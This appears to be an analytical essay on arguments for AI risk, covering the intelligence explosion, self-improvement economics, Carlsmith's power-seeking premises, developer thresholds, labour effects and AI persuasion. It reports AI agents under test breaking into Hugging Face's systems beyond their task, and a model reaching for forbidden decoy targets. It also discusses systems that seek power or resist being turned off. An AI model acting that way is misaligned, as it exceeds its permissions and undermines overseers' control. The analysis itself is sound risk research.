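Chalmers's first version of the intelligence explosion argument relies on a common scale of intelligence. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

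The last step depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations follow.

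Chalmers recognises that many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so he restates the argument without it. The restated argument requires two capacities, G and H. Systems with more G must be able to create systems with proportionately more of it, and H must be a capacity that people care about and that increases when G does. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, which can build a better one in turn, then G will explode and H will increase with it.

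Nobody has to decide whether these systems are intelligent or rank them against people overall. Chalmers points out that a system far less intelligent than people could in principle start the process, as long as it could design better systems, though he is not sure that any such system exists.

Some of the measurement problem remains, because "proportionately" depends on the scale. Suppose that four generations of programs score 10, 20, 40 and 80 on a programming test, a gain of 100 per cent each time. On a logarithmic scale, the same programs score 1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9, and the gains shrink from 30 per cent to 23 and then 19. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one. He restricts it to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence, so it still depends in part on the notion of intelligence he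 wanted to do without.

The link between G and H causes more trouble. Chalmers's formal version requires only that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. A system would meet this weak requirement even if its skill at persuasion rose by just one point for every tenfold increase in its programming ability. Such a system would gain only two points by programming a hundred times as well. This would hardly matter if G could grow for ever, but Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics impose limits, so it matters how much H a realistic amount of G brings.

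He calls the strength of these correlations an open question and warns that correlations found in people may not hold in machines. The general factor in language models' scores gives him some support, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But most of those benchmarks consist of written questions with easily checked answers, so they are poor evidence that a model that is better at programming will also be better at winning a negotiation or keeping a conspiracy secret.

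As a fallback, Chalmers argues that G need not bring H if it brings the ability to create systems with H. For example, a programmer who lacks charm might build a charming machine. This is most plausible where the builder can tell whether the work is succeeding. A chess program can learn which strategies win by playing a million games against itself, but nobody can test ways of overthrowing a government like that. A person or machine must also choose to build the dangerous system. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is either deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation.

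With his restatement, much of the difficulty is now in establishing whether the capacities are correlated. This is still an improvement, because researchers can test whether systems that get better at AI research also get better at hacking or persuasion, whereas argument might never settle whether intelligence is one thing.

### Whether the growth would continue

Even with a suitable G, growth in intelligence might not last. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom adequately supports. He doubts that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, partly because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and huge increases in computing power have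 brought much smaller gains in performance.

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This single comparison does not show that someone as far above Turing as Turing was above average would have made an equally large further advance once the easier ideas had been found.

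Progress could still speed up despite diminishing returns, because an improving AI also adds to the research effort. If ideas become twice as hard to find while AI does the work of three times as many researchers, progress still speeds up. The argument may also not depend on an explosion as large as the one Thorstad criticises. Chalmers suggests that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would have some of the same effects.

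Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI alone is enough to speed up progress in AI, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In simplified form, it requires:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

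- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same level of capability with half the computing. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to triple each year, which makes the return 1.
- The effect of capability on research is the proportional gain in research effort when AI becomes one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks.
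- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 on that index, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

With these values, an extra index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the product to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain at around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, which makes the product about 0.6. They add that the gain has been increasing.

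This condition avoids the problem with Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If Epoch doubled every number on its index, each point would add half as much to research, but each gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, so the product would not change. The condition also involves no comparison with human intelligence.

The estimate is sensitive to the growth rates assumed. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research in which efficiency grows tenfold a year if every stage of development is counted, not just the first stage of training. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the present 9 per cent. On the other hand, OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than assumed. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would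 rise to about 23 per cent. Two of the researchers, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What AI does in AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, the risk of people losing control might increase. AI already seems to speed up part of this work. According to figures from Favaro and Clark (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the average engineer added roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

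Eight times as much code does not mean that research goes eight times as fast. If AI did a quarter of all AI research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. This is Thorstad's point about slow stages. As AI's share rises, the effect could therefore be modest for some time and large later. At 90 per cent, the same calculation gives a tenfold increase in speed.

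Other figures measure how heavily researchers use AI, but not how much it achieves. According to an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 by late August. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of roughly four times from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. They find the size of these self-reported gains hard to interpret, but the upward trend clear.

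An experiment by METR gives the sceptics better evidence. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR calculated from interviews and an AI model's estimates that people had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent gain in speed. It then set six AI models to work on the task separately, with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The models started from an already highly optimised version, so the easy gains were gone, but a system that kept improving itself would soon face the same difficulty.

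The current speed of AI progress is an uncertain guide to whether an intelligence explosion has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a growth model that compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In this model, improvements can begin to compound before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without compounding. Compounding need not begin at any particular level of capability, so finding that AI had reached human level would not show that an explosion had begun.

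Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possible narrow acceleration, in which AI improves very quickly at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can easily check each result, but much more slowly at work that is harder to verify. Some of the progress might eventually carry over to other work. If it did not, Good's machines would go on designing better machines but might never acquire the skill at strategy and persuasion that premise 3 requires. We cannot tell from data on the speed of AI research whether they would acquire it.

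## Risk arguments built on specific capabilities

Many recent warnings about AI name a specific ability and a harm it could cause, and they rely little or not at all on the idea of human-level intelligence. For example, an attack on a power grid requires software that can find and exploit flaws in the grid's computers. It makes no difference whether the same software could win a negotiation or design its own successor.

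### Three properties and six premises

Carlsmith, whom the open letter cites, is also worried about people losing control of AI, but his argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on one machine dominating the world. His dangerous systems have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
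- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: their model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

A Go program lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it uses the plan to pursue an objective.

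Carlsmith says that the first property doesn't require human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. A system could have it by being superb at hacking and persuasion, even if it could not follow a film or add up a restaurant bill. Several smaller systems working together could have it too.

He then sets out six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

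| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
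| 5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. The total is therefore of little use as a measurement, but the separate premises show where people disagree, without requiring a definition of intelligence. A critic who thinks that well-behaved systems will be nearly as easy to build as badly behaved ones might give premise 3 a probability of 5 per cent, which would lower the product to about 0.6 per cent.

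The argument still relies on a comparison with people, since its standard is "the best humans". A lower standard, such as the median professional, would make premise 1 more likely and premise 5 less likely, because a system that hacks like an average programmer is unlikely to disempower anyone. The same trade-off applies to the open letter, but Carlsmith uses one standard throughout, so his premises all concern the same kind of system.

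His standard is still imprecise, as he admits. He doesn't list the tasks, and which ones give power depends on circumstances. Skill at hacking, for example, gives less power against better defences. He says he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger.

Strategic awareness is also defined by comparison with humans, roughly as being able to work out "about as well as humans can" what would happen if the system tried to stop people from turning it off. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs this property with the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This claim doesn't mention human ability and is easier to test, but a system could know both things and still understand very little about power.

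### Dangerous systems short of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", "Cyberwarfare AI" and several other kinds of advanced AI separately from AGI, and say that some of them may arrive before it. This is plausible given their test of AGI, which covers abilities that well-educated people often have and leaves out specialised know-how. Few well-educated people could make a virus or break into a well-defended computer, so a system could score 100 per cent without being able to do either. Another system might do one of these things very well and fail the test because it remembers nothing from one day to the next. The arrival of AGI may therefore be a poor marker of when the danger begins.

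### How developers' thresholds work

A capability threshold turns a claim about one ability into a rule. The developer describes a level of that ability in advance, tests each new model, and takes extra precautions if the model reaches that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's definition of a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

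- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark that tests attacks on known flaws, but its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. In trials led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into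 working attacks. These trials provide the best evidence because Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

Words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, and OpenAI both wrote the definition and applied it. But whether an attack works is a matter of fact that others could check if they had access to the model.

OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the threshold. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), the release on 3 September came with stronger protections, and OpenAI had already said that only a group of testers would have the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

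Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model is at the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It is at CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons of this kind, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

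Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model and judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2. Experts who worked with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights that few people in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, indicating that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

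Another exercise produced contrary evidence. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The teams with plant-disease specialists did slightly better than the others, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. Five teams are too few to settle much, and the specialists were not necessarily among the best in the world. But CB-2 is specifically about replacing a specialist, so the result deserves at least as much attention as the ratings.

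MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the judgement relies heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. Such evaluations are slow to repeat for each new model.

A developer can also reword a threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes in company documents, Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but it looks more demanding, since a model can help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them. A precise threshold gives little protection if the developer can raise it as its models approach it.

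### A trial with 153 novices

The claim that AI helps novices to make viruses is specific enough to test in an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, with the models' safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody received laboratory instructions, and the researchers who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

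The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. Four people with language models completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, but with only nine successes the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

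Experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had expected 27 per cent of novices to succeed with the models and 12 per cent without. The first forecast was clearly wrong, since it implied about 21 successes in the group with the models, which had only four. But the two forecasts together implied that the models would multiply a novice's chances by 2.25, and that ratio lies inside the confidence interval. The trial therefore does not refute the claim that language models more than double a novice's chances.

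Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For instance, 69 per cent of the assisted group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. This is decent evidence of a modest benefit, but it would be stronger if the team had planned the pooled analysis before the trial.

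The models had already done well on written biology tests. In the laboratory they often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the participants may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models are more capable, and their users may be more skilled, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and let participants practise the steps separately, so finishing every task did not show that a participant could set up a laboratory and carry out the whole process alone.

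Even so, the trial measured a feared effect and could have found a much larger one. The claim in the open letter's first sentence would be hard to test this way.

### Harm from systems that do badly

Some harms come from people relying on systems that do a task worse than an ordinary person would. Bender and colleagues mention a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a program translated the "good morning" in his Facebook post into Hebrew as "attack them". Anyone fluent in Arabic and Hebrew would have translated it correctly.

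Bad medical advice, one of 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues describe, does harm in the same way. Leaks of private data, also on their list, have little to do with whether a system is more or less capable than a human. A program that repeats somebody's address from its training data does the same damage however well it writes.

Harms like these can become serious for a whole society if enough people use the system. If people ask a chatbot 50 million medical questions a day and one answer in 100,000 leads to serious harm, there would be 500 cases a day. A better version with a tenth of the error rate but twenty times as many users would lead to 1,000. The increase comes from the number of users, and it would be the same whether or not the new version had overtaken the average doctor.

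### Ability and tendency

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the possibility that Astra is at the Critical level as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training.

The incident required skill at hacking, but it also required a tendency to go beyond the task, which a capability threshold doesn't measure. OpenAI later built a test with forbidden targets as decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. Behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its new model is safe. But the result suggests that a more capable model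 can be less likely to cause this kind of harm, so ranking models by ability alone could be misleading.

### Where the comparison with people returns

Most of these claims still mention people somewhere, but they do it in different ways:

| Claim | Comparison | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | The system and the best humans | Named tasks, with leading experts as opponents |
| CB-2 | A team with the model and a team with a top specialist | Expert graders who don't know which team is which |
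| CB-1 | Novices with the model and novices without it | A randomised trial |
| Critical cyber level | None, but the system must work without human help | Working attacks on hardened systems |
| Harm from errors | None | A count of errors and their consequences |

CB-1 differs most from the idea of a human-competitive machine because it compares people with other people and doesn't require the model to match anyone. Both groups in the biology trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, although a collection of videos is not human-competitive. A system well below human level at biology could therefore cross CB-1 if it filled the particular gaps that stop novices.

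Each comparison with people also specifies a group and a purpose, while the letter's phrase specifies neither. Some groups are easier to compare a model with than others. Undergraduates are easy to recruit for a trial, but there are few world-leading weapons specialists, so Anthropic relies on other experts to judge whether a model resembles one. Written tests are easier to run, but they may not measure the same thing. On a multiple-choice test of practical virology, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and the experts who took the test averaged 0.22. Yet the company does not consider the model a substitute for a top specialist, which suggests that the score does not show it to be better than experts at virology.

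Even the Critical level depends indirectly on people, because a system counts as "hardened" if it withstands most of the attackers its defenders have in mind, and until recently those attackers were human. As defences improve, a model will need to be more capable to meet the same definition.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A list of thresholds covers only the dangers people anticipated. The 2021 list by Weidinger and colleagues covered only near-term risks, so it could not have served as a warning about agents that break into another company's computers during a test. The developers' 2026 lists may have similar gaps.

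Separate thresholds can also miss combinations of abilities. Suppose a model is fairly good at hacking and persuasion but reaches the threshold for neither. It might still break into a bank's computer systems by persuading an employee to reveal a password and then exploiting a well-known software flaw. An assessor who tests one ability at a time would not see this.

Carlsmith's definition partly avoids the problem because it covers any set of tasks that gives significant power, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. But this breadth means nobody can test for it directly. Anthropic's policy contains another kind of open-ended description, covering AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic says this applies to Mythos 5.1. The description doesn't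 specify what the system would do, and two of its conditions concern how people use the system rather than how intelligent it is.

General ability is also still a useful warning sign, and developers use it that way. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1. It puts Mythos 5.1 at that level partly because the model is generally more capable than earlier models it had treated the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic began its assessment of the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 by noting that the model was no more capable overall than one it had already assessed. This shortcut is reasonable as long as models that are better at most things are usually better at dangerous things too. It could fail for a model trained specially for biology, whose overall scores might be unremarkable.

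A rise in general ability gives a developer a reason to look for new dangers, but it doesn't show which precautions to take. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was more specific. It paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems, then continued under stricter rules. The company knew what had gone wrong, so it could say what had to change before training resumed. The open letter asked for a pause because of what human-competitive systems in general might do, so it is much harder to say what would have to change before that pause could end.

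## Risks in which competing with people is the cause

A clerk can lose her job to a program that is harmless in every other way, and no capability threshold covers that harm. Her employer chose the program over her, so the comparison with people is part of the cause. For harms like this, "human-competitive" is the right idea, and it has a fairly exact economic sense. A system is competitive with people at some work if a buyer can get work from it that is at least as good, at the same cost or less. The reference group is whoever the buyer would otherwise pay, at the going wage. This standard is slightly lower than the "better and more cheaply" used in the AI Impacts surveys.

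A system that meets this definition threatens somebody's job, but so can a system that does worse work, if it is cheap enough.

### A worse worker at a lower price

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk €30 an hour to process claim forms. She processes ten an hour and makes a mistake on one form in 100. A program costs €0.10 a form and makes a mistake on four in 100. Each mistake costs the insurer €40 to correct.

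| Cost per form | Clerk | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Wages or computing | €3.00 | €0.10 |
| Mistakes | €0.40 | €1.60 |
| Total | €3.40 | €1.70 |

The program makes four times as many mistakes as the clerk, but its total cost is half as much. To keep the work, she would have to accept about €13 an hour. "At least as good" is therefore too strict a test of whether she is at risk. A better test compares total costs, including the cost of mistakes.

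Whether the program is human-competitive then depends on facts unrelated to its ability. The clerk would be cheaper if a mistake cost more than about €97, or if she worked in a country where clerks earn €5 an hour. The same program can therefore be human-competitive in Zurich but not in Dhaka, and it can become competitive in Dhaka without improving if wages there rise.

It also matters who pays for the mistakes. Suppose each mistake causes €500 of damage, but the insurer pays only €40 of it and customers whose claims go wrong bear the rest. The insurer still saves money by using the program, but the full cost of a form, including the customers' losses, rises from €8 to €20.10.

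The insurer could also keep some clerks to check the program's work. If a clerk can check 40 forms an hour and leaves one mistake in 200, each form costs €1.05, less than with either the clerk or the program alone. But even though the program helps every clerk who uses it, the insurer would need only one clerk for every four it had before, unless lower prices bring in more business.

### When comparative advantage protects wages

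Comparative advantage is economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will do everything better and leave people with no work. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade, even when one makes everything more efficiently, if each concentrates on the goods it can make by giving up the least other output.

The same reasoning applies to people and machines. Suppose an hour of machine time produces either ten engineering designs or 100 letters. A person needs ten hours for a design but can write five letters an hour, so the machine is far better at both. If designs sell for €50 each and there isn't enough machine time to meet demand, an hour of machine time spent on letters gives up €500 worth of designs. Each machine-written letter therefore costs €5 in lost design sales, and a person who writes five letters an hour can earn up to €25 an hour.

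In general, the most that a person can earn at work a machine could also do is:

highest wage = r × h / m

- r is what an hour of machine time is worth in its best use.
- h is what the person produces in an hour.
- m is what the machine produces in an hour.

The wage is high here only because machine time is scarce. If owners add machines until an hour of machine time is worth €10, the highest wage falls to €0.50. The person still has a comparative advantage in letters but can't live on the pay. The principle guarantees that some work will be worth giving to people at some wage, but not that the wage will cover food and rent.

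Wages have some protection as long as chips and electricity are too scarce to meet every valuable use of AI. They are also partly protected where the remaining human work becomes more valuable as the rest gets cheaper. If machines draft contracts for almost nothing but a lawyer has to approve each one, people may order many more contracts, and lawyers would have more to approve. Even an exact claim that AI can do every task would not be enough to predict what happens to pay.

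### Exposure scores

Applying the economic definition to a whole economy would require prices and error rates for thousands of tasks. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues made a simpler estimate of which tasks a language model could speed up. Human annotators and GPT-4 used a written rubric to judge the tasks listed for each occupation in a US government database. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needed for it, with no loss of quality. In one version of an occupation's exposure score, tasks that would also need extra software built around the model count half. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three exposed directly and four only with extra software, scores 0.5.

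The exposure score doesn't measure competitiveness, because it includes no prices and doesn't distinguish helping workers from replacing them. It was a reasonable guess about which occupations to examine, made before most employers had tried the technology. Researchers now use it to sort occupations and then check what happened to employment in them.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, with June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The most exposed groups therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers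 than they would have had if employment had grown as fast as in the other three. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

This does not mean that AI has replaced 19 per cent of young workers. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

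The study's best evidence of competition comes from data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where users mostly have Claude do the task for them, but there was no similar decline where users mostly work with Claude. It isn't obvious why interest rates or remote work would cause that difference.

Other results in the paper weaken the case. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The figure drops to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, no longer statistically significant, after also adjusting for interest rates and remote work. Adjusting for education may remove a separate cause, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good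 at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The payroll sample's coverage is also a problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in that sample but only 2 in a national survey, where it could easily have been zero.

### The explanation from remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that many researchers have blamed AI for a drop in hiring beginners that remote work caused. They say beginners are less worth hiring when work is remote, because they learn more slowly and are harder to supervise. The occupations that moved to remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI, with a correlation of 0.77. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom.

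Lambert and Schindler studied records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted, on its own, that the junior share of new hires would fall by around 5 percentage points. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They do not rule out strong effects of AI on employment.

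Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, and the decline shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that have to be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams may disagree because they used different data. Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of hiring up to 2025, mainly through online profiles and advertisements, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied employment by age up to June 2026.

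The timing partly supports both explanations. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening into 2026, long after the move to remote work. The article also suggests that remote work put routine office tasks into a form machines could read, in which case remote work prepared the way for AI to affect hiring too.

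### Graduates, firms and managers

Unemployment figures offer less support for the idea that AI is displacing beginners. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US college graduates. This is compatible with the 19 per cent gap, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. But it is evidence against the idea that AI has already left large numbers of graduates unemployed.

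The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has risen for young people without degrees as well as for graduates, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. This is reasonable evidence that the job market is weak for beginners in general, but weaker evidence against AI as the cause, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI among occupations that employ few graduates.

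The number of entry-level staff grew by 12 per cent over two years at the companies that invested most in AI, according to a study of more than 21,000 US firms described in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). But growing firms can better afford to invest, and a firm that expands with AI may take customers from competitors who then hire fewer people.

Rost and Stephany tested this choice in an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity, either for standardised work or for work that required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who imagined the less standardised work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Before the experiment, managers had said they expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners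 than for experienced staff. These are intentions, and the managers saw no prices or error rates. Still, the answers fit the clerk's case, since mistakes are usually easier to find and cheaper to correct in standardised work.

On balance, there is fairly good evidence that large US firms have hired fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI, but nobody has yet shown how much of the decline is due to AI. A direct test would compare what firms pay for AI with what beginners would have cost them for the same work, including the cost of mistakes.

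### AI against expert persuaders

The open letter asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda. Campaigns also pay people to produce propaganda. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants.

In three of the experiments, each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the policies and were paid to research them.

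| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, and the others come from pooled data.)

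In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group, and AI increased it by about 21p.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much opinions shifted, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

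The tie is the relevant result for judging whether AI argues better than a champion, but the unrestricted result matters more to a campaign manager, who has no reason to slow the model down. Even if the model only tied, she would probably choose it because it costs less. The canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost over £23, while a model can produce a few thousand words for well under a pound. This is the best evidence so far that AI is human-competitive, in the economic sense, at something a society might fear.

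The study is much less informative about effects across a society. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. If a campaign held one such conversation with 1 per cent of voters, the lasting shift averaged over the whole electorate would be about 0.02 points. The study didn't test whether repeated conversations would add up to much more.

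The participants were also paid to stay and talk to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that AI may not always reach the people it is meant to persuade. Much also depends on whether AI replaces other persuasion or adds to it. If both sides in an election use equally good models, their efforts may largely cancel out. The companies that supply the models could then favor one side by deciding what the models will argue for.

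With AI, a government also no longer has to find, say, 1,000 people willing to write its propaganda, some of whom may refuse, leak or resign. No experiment on conversations can measure this effect.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this thought to society as a whole. Their argument needs no sudden loss of control and no AI system that seeks power. In slightly rearranged form, it runs:

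1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
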